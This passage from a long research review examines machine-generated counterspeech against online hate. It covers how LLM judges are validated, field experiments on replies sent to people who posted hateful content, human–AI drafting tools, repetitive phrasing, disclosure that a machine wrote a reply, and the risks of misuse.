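A judge can be poor on single replies and still rank whole systems well, because random errors cancel out over many posts. Suppose people prefer system A to system B on 70 per cent of posts, and a judge with random errors picks the same winner as people only 60 per cent of the time. The judge will pick A on 54 per cent of posts (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4). Over the 2,278 posts in Zubiaga and colleagues' full test set, A is almost certain to come out ahead. Over 20 posts, A would fail to come out ahead about 45 per cent of the time.

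Averaging over more posts does not remove errors that depend on the system. If a judge favours long replies, adding posts only makes the wordier system's apparent advantage more certain. A good ranking of nine systems, some of them obviously weak, is also little help to a developer comparing two versions of the same strong model.

The kind of reply being judged also matters. The experts gave 95 per cent of Alali and colleagues' human-written replies a 1 or 2 for coherence, which leaves few differences for a judge to detect. In CSEval, GPT-4 judged a wider range of machine replies and had been calibrated to the same group of experts. Alali and colleagues left out closed models because others could not reliably repeat the tests, so their results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

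### When the references are poor

CSEval's suitability scale runs from 1 to 3, and higher is better. In Alali and colleagues' study, half of the 1,386 human-written replies with a suitability score received a 1, and only 151 received a 3. About 80 per cent scored 1 or 2 out of 5 for relevance. If these scores are right, a model could closely match human-written references and still produce unsuitable replies.

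There is some reason to doubt the released expert scores. The CSEval paper gives two human references as examples, both with a suitability of 3 and one with a relevance of 5. None of the replies that Alali and colleagues analysed has a relevance of 5, so the released scores may differ from those the paper describes. The relevance and coherence scales are probably not reversed, because most judges' scores rise with the experts'. Suitability scores show no such relation, so this check can't rule out a reversed scale. If the expert scores contain errors, the judges may be better than their kappas suggest.

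Zubiaga and colleagues' annotators gave the human replies an overall score of 3.50 out of 5 and Zephyr's 4.25, though on only ten posts. Anyone using human replies as references should have them rated together with the machine replies, because matching a reference doesn't show that a reply is good unless the reference's quality is known.

### An order for the checks

A practical evaluation can start with checks that take little effort and can rule out a generator early. It can then add an automatic judge only once there are human ratings to test it against.

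1. **Check for repetition.** Generate replies to a few hundred posts, count the refusals, and look for repeated phrases and openings across the whole set.
2. **Rate specificity.** Have people run the swap check on about 100 replies. A generator that fails it needs more than better wording.
3. **Check the facts.** List every figure, name, event and source in a sample and look each one up. Do this before anyone compares the replies, because invented details can make a reply more convincing.
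4. **Compare blind with human replies.** Mix in replies by people who know the subject, hide the authorship, vary the order and keep the lengths similar. Ask the raters to choose the better reply for a named purpose, such as informing an undecided reader, and also whether they would post either one. Include members of the targeted group among the raters.
5. **Validate a judge on these ratings.** Calculate kappa between the human raters first, then between the judge and the raters, on replies that played no part in writing the judge's prompt. Swap the order of each pair to see whether the verdict changes. Add some refusals, padded replies and false statistics to see whether the judge rewards them. Choose a judge from a different model family than the generator, and don't use it both to select replies and to grade them. If it agrees with the raters on systems but not on single replies, use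 it only to compare systems.

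## Testing replies on people who post hate

The people who rate counterspeech are rarely those whose behaviour it is meant to change. The crowd workers in Cima and colleagues' study, for example, had to guess whether a reply would persuade the comment's author. Asking the people who posted the comments would only partly help, because people who say they will behave civilly often don't, a problem that Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) call the intention-behaviour gap in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* therefore treats persuasiveness and specificity as qualities that readers perceive in a text, not as measures of its effect.

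In a field experiment, researchers find people who have just posted something hateful, randomly assign each person one of the replies or none, and record what they do next. Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, so a large enough difference afterwards can be attributed to the replies.

Researchers usually measure three things. The first is whether the author deletes the post, which may reflect regret but also embarrassment or fear of an employer's reaction. The second is how many hateful posts the author writes over the following weeks, as identified by a classifier or a list of keywords. The third is the average toxicity of everything the author writes, which also includes rudeness unrelated to hate, such as insults about football.

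### Empathy messages on Twitter

In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) tested prewritten messages on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets in English. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they replied publicly from six accounts they controlled by hand. One group received an appeal to empathy, such as "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". Another received a warning that friends and family could see the tweet, and a third received a humorous animal picture with a caption asking them to stop tweeting. A control group of 538 users got no reply.

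Users in the empathy group were 8.4 percentage points more likely than the control group to delete the tweet, and they sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks. These effects are about 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much users differ from one another. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect.

The evidence is weaker than the headline result suggests. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the reply had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. It was 0.009 for deletion and 0.056 for later xenophobic tweets, but correcting for testing several outcomes raised these to 0.053 and 0.112. The empathy group also sent about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not change significantly, so the message may have made people tweet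 less without making them less hostile. A joint test across four outcomes did find some evidence that empathy had an effect (p = 0.017).

A year later, many of the same researchers ran a larger experiment with 2,102 users, which Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*. Three groups received messages about the target's point of view, asking them to imagine belonging to the targeted minority, to remember being attacked on Twitter themselves, or to consider a friend from that minority who had been hurt by such tweets. A fourth group received a disapproving message saying that they shouldn't use such language and that Twitter was nicer when people were respectful. The table combines the three perspective groups.

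| Reply | Deleted the tweet | Xenophobic share of later tweets | Likes on the original tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 0.6% | 1.98 |
| Disapproval | 6.6% | 0.3% | 1.50 |
| Perspective | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.91 |

The evidence for a rise in deletion after perspective messages is fairly strong, with a p-value of 0.003, or 0.012 after correction. The fall in later xenophobic tweets could be due to chance.

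Of the messages tested in these field experiments, the disapproval message comes closest to general denouncing. Its deletion result fell between those for silence and the perspective messages, but either difference could be due to chance. It drew no more hostility than the other messages. Across all four groups, users wrote 418 replies to the counterspeech. In 180 of these, they repeated their position or attacked the account. Only 13, or 3 per cent, contained apologies of the kind Wright and colleagues had looked for.

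The perspective messages were templates too. The researchers inserted the name of the group under attack but did not respond to what the tweet claimed. The experiment shows that a template can get some people to delete a post, but not whether a specific answer would work better.

### Fixed messages against Llama 3

Bär and colleagues tested this with a language model. In June and July 2024, they searched X (formerly Twitter) for words associated with hatred of religious and ethnic groups. They checked the posts by hand and randomly assigned each user to one of five groups. The analysis covers 2,664 users, or about 530 per group. Each user received at most one public reply, and the researchers tracked the users' posts for two weeks.

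Two groups received fixed messages written by experts, with five versions for each group. The empathy messages encouraged kindness, with lines such as "Together, we can build a kinder world". The warnings said that employers, friends and relatives might see the post, and that it could cause legal trouble or regret. Two other groups received replies generated by Llama 3 70B, a model Meta released in 2024. It was prompted to address the content of the post and explain why it was harmful in 30 to 40 words. Depending on the group, the reply also had to show empathy with the targets or warn the author of personal and professional consequences. The fifth group received no reply.

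| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Generated empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Fixed warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Generated warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

These are raw averages. Bär and colleagues then adjusted for differences between users, such as how much hate they had posted before, and found four differences with p-values below 0.05:

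- Users who received the fixed warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts than users who received nothing (p = 0.022).
- Users who received the generated warning wrote 0.84 more than users who received the fixed one (p = 0.032).
- Toxicity rose by 2.80 percentage points more after generated empathy than after fixed empathy (p = 0.048).
- Users who received generated empathy were 2.89 points less likely to delete the post than users who received nothing (p = 0.035).

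The most successful reply in the experiment would fit under any hateful post, which is evidence that a generic reply can change its author's behaviour. The generated replies did not significantly outperform the fixed ones on any of the three outcomes, so the experiment also counts against the idea that it helps to have a model tailor the reply.

### How firm the result is

Two of the four differences are between one kind of reply and another, so they don't show whether generated replies do harm compared with no reply, as the paper's title suggests they may. Users who received the generated warning wrote about as many hateful posts as those who received nothing. The only significant harm compared with no reply was the drop in deletions after generated empathy. Fixed empathy lowered deletions by almost as much, 2.62 points (p = 0.055), so the cause is more likely to be the appeal to empathy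 than the model. Perhaps people become more stubborn when a stranger publicly appeals to their empathy.

Bär and colleagues compared four kinds of reply with silence on three outcomes. They also compared generated replies with fixed ones for two strategies on the same outcomes, making 18 comparisons in all. If no reply had any effect, about one of the 18 would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance. Four did, more than expected, but none was close to 0.003, the threshold under a strict and common correction that divides 0.05 by the number of tests.

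The first two differences in the list also both involve the group that received the fixed warning. If that group happened to be calmer than the adjustment could account for, the fixed warning would look effective and the generated one would look harmful beside it. When the researchers allowed for X's paying subscribers reacting differently, the gap between the two warnings was no longer significant (p = 0.107). Even if the first three effects are exactly as large as reported, an identical experiment would have only a 51 to 63 per cent chance of finding each one again at p < 0.05.

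The measurements also add some noise. The researchers collected at most the latest 100 posts from the two weeks, so for someone who posts 50 times a day they saw only the last two days. They also replied to some posts that were political insults rather than attacks on a group. One published example calls President Joe Biden a Nazi, and another calls an investor a parasite.

### What differed between the replies

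People wrote all the fixed messages and Llama 3 wrote all the tailored ones. No group received replies that a person had written for each post, as #iamhere members do, so the experiment cannot show whether the tailored replies failed because they were tailored or because Llama 3 wrote them. Bär and colleagues suggest that users may have recognised machine writing and resented it, but did not ask users who they thought had written the replies.

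The fixed warnings also differed in content, dealing almost entirely with the post author's own interests, whereas Llama 3's warnings usually denounced the post first. Its reply to a short insult to Islam said that such speech can lead to violence against Muslims, then mentioned the author's reputation, and ended with a call to respect all religions. The reputation point took up only half a sentence, although someone who doesn't care about Muslims may still care about his job. In a survey of 500 people, generated and human-written warnings were equally recognisable as warnings, so the model had at least followed the instruction.

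The tailored replies weren't always very specific, either. Llama 3 answered a complaint that Muslims never support Christians by saying that Muslims have diverse views and that people should focus on "building bridges, not stereotypes". Most of that reply would suit a complaint about any religion. The experiment tested replies from a 2024 model that had been asked to be specific, but nobody rated whether they were. The researchers also tried GPT-4 and saw no difference in quality, but they did not test its replies on users.

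### Why empathy stopped working

Appeals to empathy raised deletions by 8.4 points in 2020 and 2021 and by 3.6 points a year later. In 2024, Bär and colleagues' fixed empathy messages lowered deletions by 2.6 points. Warnings had no consistent effect in the earlier tests but produced the best result in Bär and colleagues' experiment.

Bär and colleagues attribute this to X having become more hostile, which gave users less reason to fear disapproval. That may be right, but it fits less well with the warning's success, because a warning also depends on other people disapproving.

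The messages also differed. The earlier ones were short and often named the group that the tweet had hurt, while Bär and colleagues' fixed empathy messages named no group and gave several sentences of general advice about kindness. If that explains the difference in results, a template could work better with the right group's name filled in, although Llama 3's empathetic replies often named the group and did no better at getting tweets deleted.

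The users may also have differed. Hangartner and colleagues' two figures for deletion, 8.4 points and 0.21 standard deviations, imply a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what we would expect if about a fifth of users deleted their tweets. In the later experiments, only 5 to 7 per cent of users who got no reply deleted their posts. Part of the gap arises because the 2021 analysis kept tweets that users had deleted before the reply went out, which made up 5.5 per cent of the sample. The rest suggests that the first experiment reached people who were more willing to retract their posts.

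### Two larger trials of fixed messages

Hemphill, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots*, had a program answer insults on Reddit between November 2019 and April 2020. The program chose at random from 35 prewritten replies, which ranged from scolding to "Hey man, do you need a hug?" Nearly 3,000 users received a reply, and about 21,000 served as a control group.

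The overall results reported by Hemphill and colleagues don't support their conclusion that automated replies can reduce insults. Users who received a reply were just as likely to insult someone in the following week as those who didn't. They posted an average of 1.17 to 1.28 insults, depending on the kind of reply, compared with 1.14 in the control group. Replies were associated with fewer insults only among people who had often insulted others, and even for them insults did not become a smaller share of their comments. Memes received the most upvotes from other users, but frequent insulters who got one went on to post more insults than the model otherwise predicted.

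The largest trial tested advertisements rather than replies. In *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied 73,136 X users in Nigeria who had engaged with ethnic hatred. For 20 weeks, half of them were eligible to see a 42-second video advertisement in which Nigerian celebrities promoted tolerance. The video appeared whatever the user had posted. Hateful posts and reposts fell by 2.5 per cent (p = 0.032), or by an estimated 5.5 per cent among the users the advertisements reached. About three quarters of the effect lasted for the next four months.

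Total posting fell by 4.6 per cent, so the videos did not clearly make users' posts less hateful on average. The effect also came mainly from people who had posted relatively little hate. Accounts whose posts participants had previously shared also received fewer hateful reposts, apparently even from people outside the experiment. An automated message sent to everyone can change behaviour slightly, but detecting a change of a few per cent took tens of thousands of users.

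### Conversations instead of single replies

Longer exchanges with a model have produced much better results in research measuring beliefs. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that fights antisemitism, supported an experiment with 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. According to the ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, participants described their belief and their evidence for it. One group then discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model instructed to debunk it with facts. A second group chatted with the model about working from home, and a third read only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory.

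The debunking conversations substantially reduced belief compared with both other groups. They also improved attitudes towards Jews among participants who had started with an unfavourable view. The bare label is close to a denunciation, so this is direct evidence that a specific argument can do more than disapproval. But the argument was also much longer than the label, and its length may explain some or all of the difference.

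The ADL experiment gave the model advantages that a reply on X would lack. Participants had agreed to take part and had explained their reasons before the model answered. If its first argument missed the point, they could say so and get another. A public reply from a stranger is uninvited, and its recipient may find it humiliating to back down in front of an audience. The experiment also measured what participants said they believed, not what they later posted.

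In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also studied conversations of several turns with people who had consented, but they measured behaviour. They worked with the moderators of seven Reddit forums and invited users to talk privately with a chatbot after moderators had removed one of their comments and a classifier had rated it toxic. Between August 2023 and April 2024, 893 people agreed, about 12 per cent of those invited. Some formed a control group, and the others talked to GPT-3.5 or, later, GPT-4. The chatbots told stories, explained the forum's rules or encouraged users to reflect. The median conversation had three messages from each side.

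About a fifth of the conversations with the chatbot included some self-reflection, and one user said that talking had been cathartic and promised to spread less toxicity. Another fifth contained hostility or trolling, and several users found the chatbot condescending. A less confrontational opening brought more reflection and less hostility. But over the following four weeks, no version of the chatbot significantly changed users' toxicity, how much they posted or how often moderators removed their comments. Users who had reflected on their behaviour improved no more than the others.

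This is an example of the intention-behaviour gap, although the experiment may have missed a small effect. Consent and several turns of conversation were evidently not enough to produce a measurable change. The two experiments also had different aims. A model can try to refute a false belief about Jews, but many of the Reddit users already knew that they had been rude. One said he enjoyed being able to vent without consequences, and facts are of little use against that motive.

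### People who only read the exchange

Bär and colleagues did not measure bystanders' reactions, and Gennaro and colleagues measured them only indirectly, through likes. Hateful tweets that received a perspective message got fewer than half as many likes as those that received no message (p = 0.040, or 0.080 after correction). The study counted deleted tweets as having no likes, but the extra deletions affected fewer than 4 per cent of tweets and cannot explain much of the difference unless those tweets were unusually popular. The reply may have discouraged other people from approving of the tweet, or bystanders may have agreed with it as much as before but been less willing to show it.

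Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes of Norms*, recruited bystanders who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet, and showed each one eight hateful posts with chatbot replies. Participants generally found the chatbot credible but its reasoning shallow. Replies that corrected falsehoods or gave facts mostly worked better than replies that denounced the author or expressed support for the targets. The effect on willingness to speak up was mixed. Good replies encouraged some participants to respond but made others feel they no longer needed to. Poor replies discouraged some and annoyed others into responding themselves. The study measured attitudes and intentions, so the same gap between saying and doing applies. The participants also already opposed hate speech, so the results tell us little about undecided readers.

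Evidence from ordinary conversations is less favourable to replying with facts. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (Lasser, Herderich and colleagues, 2025) analysed 130,127 German Twitter discussions from 2015 to 2018, many of them about refugees. Less hate followed when people gave a plain opinion without insults, even if they offered no supporting facts. This held for the next tweet by the person who received the reply, for the rest of the discussion and for the platform as a whole on a given day. Sarcasm also helped in some analyses. Constructive comments were followed by less toxic language but more tweets that resembled the speech of organised political groups.

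The category of constructive comments included facts and honest questions, but also criticizing someone's choice of words. Because the category mixes counter-narrative with denouncing, the results cannot show which of them caused the trouble. Lasser and colleagues matched similar tweets to make the comparisons fairer, but people may still have offered plain opinions mainly in discussions that were already calm.

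### An experiment that could settle it

The missing comparison needs five groups. One receives no reply, and the others receive one of these:

| | Same message for everyone | New reply to each post |
|---|---|---|
| **Written by people** | Fixed, human | Fresh, human |
| **Written by a model** | Fixed, generated | Fresh, generated |

If fresh replies beat fixed ones whether people or a model write them, tailoring helps. If fresh replies win only when people write them, the problem lies with the model. If they win in neither case, specificity probably matters little to people who post hate, whatever its effect on readers. All four kinds of reply should use the same strategy, length and accounts, and the model should be current. Before sending any replies, the researchers should run a swap check to confirm that the fresh ones are more specific.

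The number of users depends on the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose a fixed message leads 6.6 per cent of users to delete their post and a fresh one leads 8.7 per cent to do so, the same gap that Gennaro and colleagues saw between disapproval and perspective messages. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at p < 0.05, the usual formula is:

n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

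With p₁ = 0.066 and p₂ = 0.087, this gives about 2,500 users per group. The number of later hateful posts would be a better main outcome than deletion, because a user can delete one post and write ten more. Bär and colleagues' results imply a standard deviation of about seven posts after adjustment, so detecting a difference of half a post would take about 3,100 users per group. A reasonable target is 15,000 users in total, more than five times as many as Bär and colleagues had. Gennaro and colleagues lost 14 per cent of their sample, mostly to suspensions, so ending with 15,000 users would require recruiting about 17,500.

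Researchers should name one main outcome in advance. People who don't know which reply each user received should check a sample of the users' later posts. To measure the effect on bystanders, researchers could count likes and show the same exchanges to undecided readers, asking what they think of the targeted group before, just after and a month later. They should also show the exchanges to members of that group.

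Recruitment would take most of a year at the pace of Bär and colleagues, who recruited 2,778 users in seven weeks. Writing the fresh human replies would take the most work, about 470 hours for 3,500 replies at CONAN's pace of eight minutes each.

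## Dividing the work between people and models

People can write every reply by hand when the number of posts is limited. At eight minutes per reply, answering each of the nearly 22,000 reports that REspect! im Netz received in 2025 would take about 2,900 hours. Five people could do this in a year if they wrote for no more than three hours a day, the limit for CONAN's sessions. No organisation could do the same for a whole platform, so the right division of work depends partly on how many posts an organisation intends to answer.

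The table compares four arrangements. The times for the first two come from sessions with fact-checkers and staff and volunteers from non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

| Arrangement | Cost and speed | Specificity | Main risk of error | Strain on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes | About 8 minutes of work | High with trained or motivated writers, low with crowd workers | One writer's mistake in one reply | Highest: reading, writing and possible abuse |
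| A model drafts and a person edits | 2 to 8 minutes of work | Depends on the editor | Invented facts that the editor misses | Less writing, but as much reading |
| A program sends a vetted fixed message | Almost nothing after the first | Low | The message doesn't suit the post | Low |
| A model replies unsupervised | Seconds, at little cost | Varies | Nobody catches invented facts or misread posts | Low for staff, but targets see the mistakes |

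A fixed warning got the best result in the experiment on X. A fixed message suits an organisation that wants to change the author's behaviour and has no particular claim to correct. When the audience is bystanders who wonder whether a claim is true, the realistic choice is between the first two rows of the table.

### What counterspeakers want from a tool

*Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (Mun, Buerger and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with ten activists who had systematically responded to hatred for two to ten years, in countries including Cameroon, Ethiopia, France and the United States. It also draws on a survey of 342 Mechanical Turk workers, nearly all of them American. Of the workers surveyed, 70 per cent had responded to hateful speech at some point, even if just with a downvote, but only 8 per cent did so often.

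The survey let people give several reasons for staying silent. Most (73 per cent) thought a response would have no impact, and 31 per cent feared anger or threats. Smaller groups did not know what to say (22 per cent), had no time (21 per cent) or could not find the words (17 per cent). A drafting tool helps with the last three problems but does little about the two most common ones. It also doesn't shorten the search for posts, and one activist spent up to two hours looking for conversations worth joining.

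Help with facts was the most popular kind of support. Among survey participants, 58 per cent liked the idea of a tool that suggests facts, and 66 per cent liked the idea of a bot that posts relevant ones. This help also needs the most checking, because models sometimes generate false claims. The activists were interested in software that finds hateful posts, but they wanted to control everything after that. Many survey participants were happy to leave more of the work to the program, including posting for them anonymously.

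Both groups feared that replies written by a machine would be worthless. One activist said that once people notice a bot, "it loses all credibility". Another compared automated counterspeech to online petitions, which let people feel they have done their part. A survey participant said a tool would be convenient because "I would be able to 'blame' it on the AI". An activist also worried that models trained on Western data would misjudge hate speech in Cameroon. In *Behind the Counter* (2024), a study of what motivates and deters counterspeakers, many participants likewise preferred getting help with ideas over being given a finished reply.

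### Drafting tools in use

These opinions were about imagined tools. In *Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages*, Chung, Tekiroğlu and colleagues (2021) tested a real one with 112 operators from three organisations in Britain, France and Italy. When an operator with access to suggestions entered an anti-Muslim post, the tool searched CONAN for similar posts and showed four of the existing replies, without generating new text. The operator could edit one or write a new reply.

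Operators edited 999 suggestions and wrote 335 new replies. Depending on the country, an edited reply took 2.1 to 5.0 minutes and a new one took 3.6 to 5.0 minutes. Replies written without the tool took about eight minutes, but these were timed in separate sessions, so the true time saving may be smaller.

People made more than 0.4 edits per word, which is about as much work as rewriting the text. Seeing arguments therefore seems to have saved more time than having sentences ready to send. Writers who saw the suggestions, rejected them and wrote new replies still needed only about half the usual time, which also supports this.

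In *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Martone, Bonaldi and Guerini (2026) tested counterspeech drafts generated by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the model writing guidelines along with fact-checking articles, NGO reports or both. Twelve NGO operators and eleven fact-checkers then revised 324 drafts, leaving 40 per cent unchanged.

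The experts took about eight minutes per draft, the same time CONAN's operators needed to write a reply from scratch. The comparison is a little unfair because the experts also had to mark the passages in the documents that supported each reply. Still, the similar times suggest that a draft full of facts saves typing but not the slower work of checking the facts.

Volunteers who compared drafts with their edited versions preferred the edited ones in 63 to 68 per cent of judgements, depending on the question. They saw only pairs with substantial edits, so the result doesn't show whether the 40 per cent of drafts left untouched should have been sent unedited.

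Two other trials also found limited benefit from AI tools. In *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, ten people answered three posts by hand and then answered the same posts with a browser tool. The average time rose from 2.5 to 3.9 minutes, although practice should have made the second round faster. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 550 people to answer vaccine-sceptical posts alone or with one of three tools built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. People with a tool rated their replies as more effective (6.0 to 6.2 out of 7, against 5.7 without one) but less true to their own tone (5.7 to 5.8, against 6.3).

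In Li and colleagues' randomized comparison, participants given an AI writing tool were no more willing to post their replies than those without it. Li and colleagues still argue that such tools could draw more people into counterspeech, because participants who thought their reply was effective were also more willing to post it. That correlation is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison. The study also did not ask readers whether the replies were more persuasive.

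### How the template comes back

An editor usually sees one draft at a time, and a phrase like "it's important to recognize that" looks harmless in a single draft. "Important" and "recognize" were the most common word pair in the drafts that GPT-4o mini wrote from NGO guidelines. The NGO operators often cut the phrase, and their editing lowered the repetition rate of these drafts from 7.3 to 5.5. When operators and fact-checkers both edited drafts based on combined guidelines, the operators lowered the rate from 5.8 to 4.6, while the fact-checkers left it at about 4.8 and kept the phrase more often. Martone and colleagues suggest that the fact-checkers were less tired of the phrase because they had seen it less in their other drafts. The comparison is rough because the fact-checkers edited only 32 of the combined drafts, but the explanation is plausible.

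The second route is many writers using one model. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had 38 writers produce 300 short essays on ten topics. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with suggestions from GPT-3, and a third with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. They accepted about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and the models supplied about a third of the text.

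Essays written with InstructGPT resembled one another more than essays that people wrote alone, with an average similarity between their main points of 0.166 against 0.154. With GPT-3 the average was 0.158, and that increase could be due to chance. The sentences that people typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the similarity came mainly from the suggestions they accepted. The difference between the two models also supports the suspicion that preference optimisation, more than language models as such, makes text uniform.

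The effect is small, but it could be larger in a two-sentence reply, which leaves less room for the writer's own thoughts than a 300-word essay. There is some sign of the same effect outside the laboratory. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that the complexity of writing on several online platforms varied less after ChatGPT's launch, though other changes at the time may have contributed.

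Using the same tool is riskiest for groups like #iamhere, because fifty members who reply with it under one article could easily look like one person with fifty accounts.

### Letting people choose the argument

Drafting tools usually have a person review the text at the end, but it may be better for the person to choose the argument before the model writes anything. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) divided story writing into planning, writing, reviewing and revising, and had a person take one of these roles while a model did the rest. Stories with a human planner were more varied than fully automatic ones and just as creative. Human writers and reviewers added much less variety, while human revisers added variety but made the stories less creative. These findings may not carry over to counterspeech, because the study tested stories and a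 creative reply to a hateful post isn't necessarily persuasive.

A tool needs to follow users' ideas as well as ask for them. The browser tool required every user to enter a thought, but its prompt put the instruction to be empathetic above that input. Requests for sarcasm or facts often had no effect, and participants called the suggestions generic. One objected to the line "I understand where you're coming from", saying "I do not like these textbook phrases."

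A tool can also offer arguments and sources and let the person write the reply. In the vaccine trial, one version had a "Give me a hint" button, and participants started with it in 51 per cent of sessions. *PEACE 2.0* (2026) describes a website that explains why a post is hateful and retrieves evidence from human-rights sources, but it then writes a reply too. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration to Support Learning in Counterspeech Writing* (2024) presents CounterQuill, which takes users through a lesson and a brainstorming session before any co-writing. The writing assistant in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) makes suggestions only on request and can imitate the user's style from a sample. It is unclear whether any of these designs keeps different people's replies distinct.

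An organisation can keep a log of everything it sends and search it for repeated phrases. It could also use the log to choose which replies to suggest to operators. Chung and colleagues propose favouring suggestions that differ from those operators have already used, because even a careful paraphrase repeats the original's argument.

### Saying that a machine wrote it

Mun and colleagues argue that a bot should clearly disclose that it isn't human, but they are less certain about replies that a person and a model wrote together. Hiding a model's role is risky because stock phrases often reveal it, and Cima and colleagues warn that a reply that seems artificial can lose credibility and leave people feeling deceived or dismissed. However, labeling a reply as machine-written gives the person it answers an easy reason to ignore what it says.

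Nobody seems to have measured how much a label weakens counterspeech by showing people the same reply with and without one. Two results suggest the effect may be tolerable. Bystanders in the study by Wang and colleagues generally found a bot credible, and in Cima and colleagues' experiment the versions that seemed most human were not the most persuasive. But neither study tested the people whose posts the replies were meant to answer, who have more reason to look for an excuse to dismiss them.

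The argument for disclosure is strong for an unsupervised account, since no person vouches for each reply. For an edited reply, a reasonable test is whether the sender could defend every sentence without going back to the model. Most NGO operators use fake profiles for their own safety, which complicates the matter. An organisation's official account would also protect them, and readers would know who was responsible. Whatever it decides, the organisation has to check the platform's rules on automated accounts and the labelling laws of the countries where it posts.

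### Misuse, mistakes and the cost of silence

A program that writes counterspeech will write other kinds of replies if somebody changes the prompt. With enough accounts, its owner could bury a discussion or make a small campaign look like a popular movement. The #iamhere groups' practice of liking one another's replies would work just as well to hide criticism of a government. Mun and colleagues point out that counterspeech can serve to suppress dissent under authoritarian rule. A state that classed criticism of its army as hatred could use the same software unchanged. Honest use would be easier to distinguish from these abuses if the operator used one identifiable account, limited replies per discussion and kept a public log.

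Well-meant systems also reply to the wrong people. Suppose one comment in 100 is hateful, and a classifier catches 90 per cent of the hateful comments but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 comments, it flags 90 hateful ones and 495 others. About 85 per cent of the automatic replies would go to people who had posted nothing hateful, some of whom may have been posting counterspeech themselves. A person who checks each post before replying prevents most of these errors.

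Defenders of automation can reply that most hateful posts get no careful human answer, so automated replies should be compared with silence. Silence has a downside. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* cites research that links exposure to hate speech with distress, a weaker sense of safety and the normalization of hostility. The volume of hate speech may also be growing. At a panel described in Solidarity with OTHERS's *Double-Edged Role of AI* (2026), Coşkun Yorulmaz argued that AI lets people reproduce hateful narratives across languages and platforms at unprecedented speed.

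This is a good reason to answer more posts, but a weaker reason to let a model answer them unsupervised. A fixed message also keeps a post from going unanswered, and on X the generated replies did no better than a fixed message. Unsupervised generation would have to show some advantage over a fixed message, perhaps in its effect on bystanders, to justify its extra risks.

### One reply, from post to sending

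Martone and colleagues wrote a post asking whether readers have heard that Canada is trying to make it illegal "to even protest against LGBTQ stuff", and whether people will soon lose the right to an opinion. The post is a good test of the drafting arrangement. The facts below come from a 2023 Associated Press article that the researchers used. The draft and the final reply are invented.

1. The editor decides whether to answer. The post contains no insult, and complaining about a bill is lawful. It is worth answering because it exaggerates a real proposal in a way that feeds resentment of LGBT people. That rules out a warning or a denunciation and makes bystanders the audience. If the editor can't say what the false claim is, the post should leave the queue.

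2. Before asking for a draft, the editor reads the source and picks the argument. Opposition members of Ontario's legislature had proposed letting the province's attorney general temporarily ban intimidation, including threats and homophobic protests, within 100 metres of certain properties. The argument is that this is much narrower than a national ban. A search tool can find such sources, but somebody has to open them. When Nath and colleagues audited 100 items that their system had retrieved, 92 per cent of the evidence came from institutional or mainstream sources, which leaves 8 per cent that did not. Even a respectable source can be out of date.

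3. The model returns a draft: "It's important to recognize that everyone deserves respect. The claim that Canada is banning protests is false, and this law keeps people safe." The editor checks each statement. The draft calls a bill a law, and a flat "false" goes too far, because the bill would have allowed a ban on some protests. The editor also looks up what has happened to the bill since 2023. Confident verdicts and undated facts are the usual signs of trouble at this stage.

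4. The editor then checks the wording against a short list. The guidelines in *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), a dataset of counterspeech conversations, would do. They include challenging the claim and not the person, avoiding labels such as "racist", and supporting those under attack. The draft's first sentence would fit under almost any post, so it goes. The new version reads: "That was a 2023 bill in Ontario, not a national ban. It covered threats and homophobic protests within 100 metres of certain properties, and only temporarily. Nobody should have to walk past threats to get into a building."

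5. The editor searches the log for the same argument under the same article. If a colleague has already made it, a like for the colleague's comment may do more good than a second copy. Otherwise the editor posts the reply from the organisation's account.

6. Someone reads the responses over the next day or two and publicly corrects any error. Once a week, a supervisor looks at the log as a whole. It is a bad sign if editors approve more and more drafts unchanged or within seconds, if the same openings return, or if people keep answering "bot". The supervisor should also reread a sample of the original posts to see how many were hateful, and ask the editors how they are coping with the reading.
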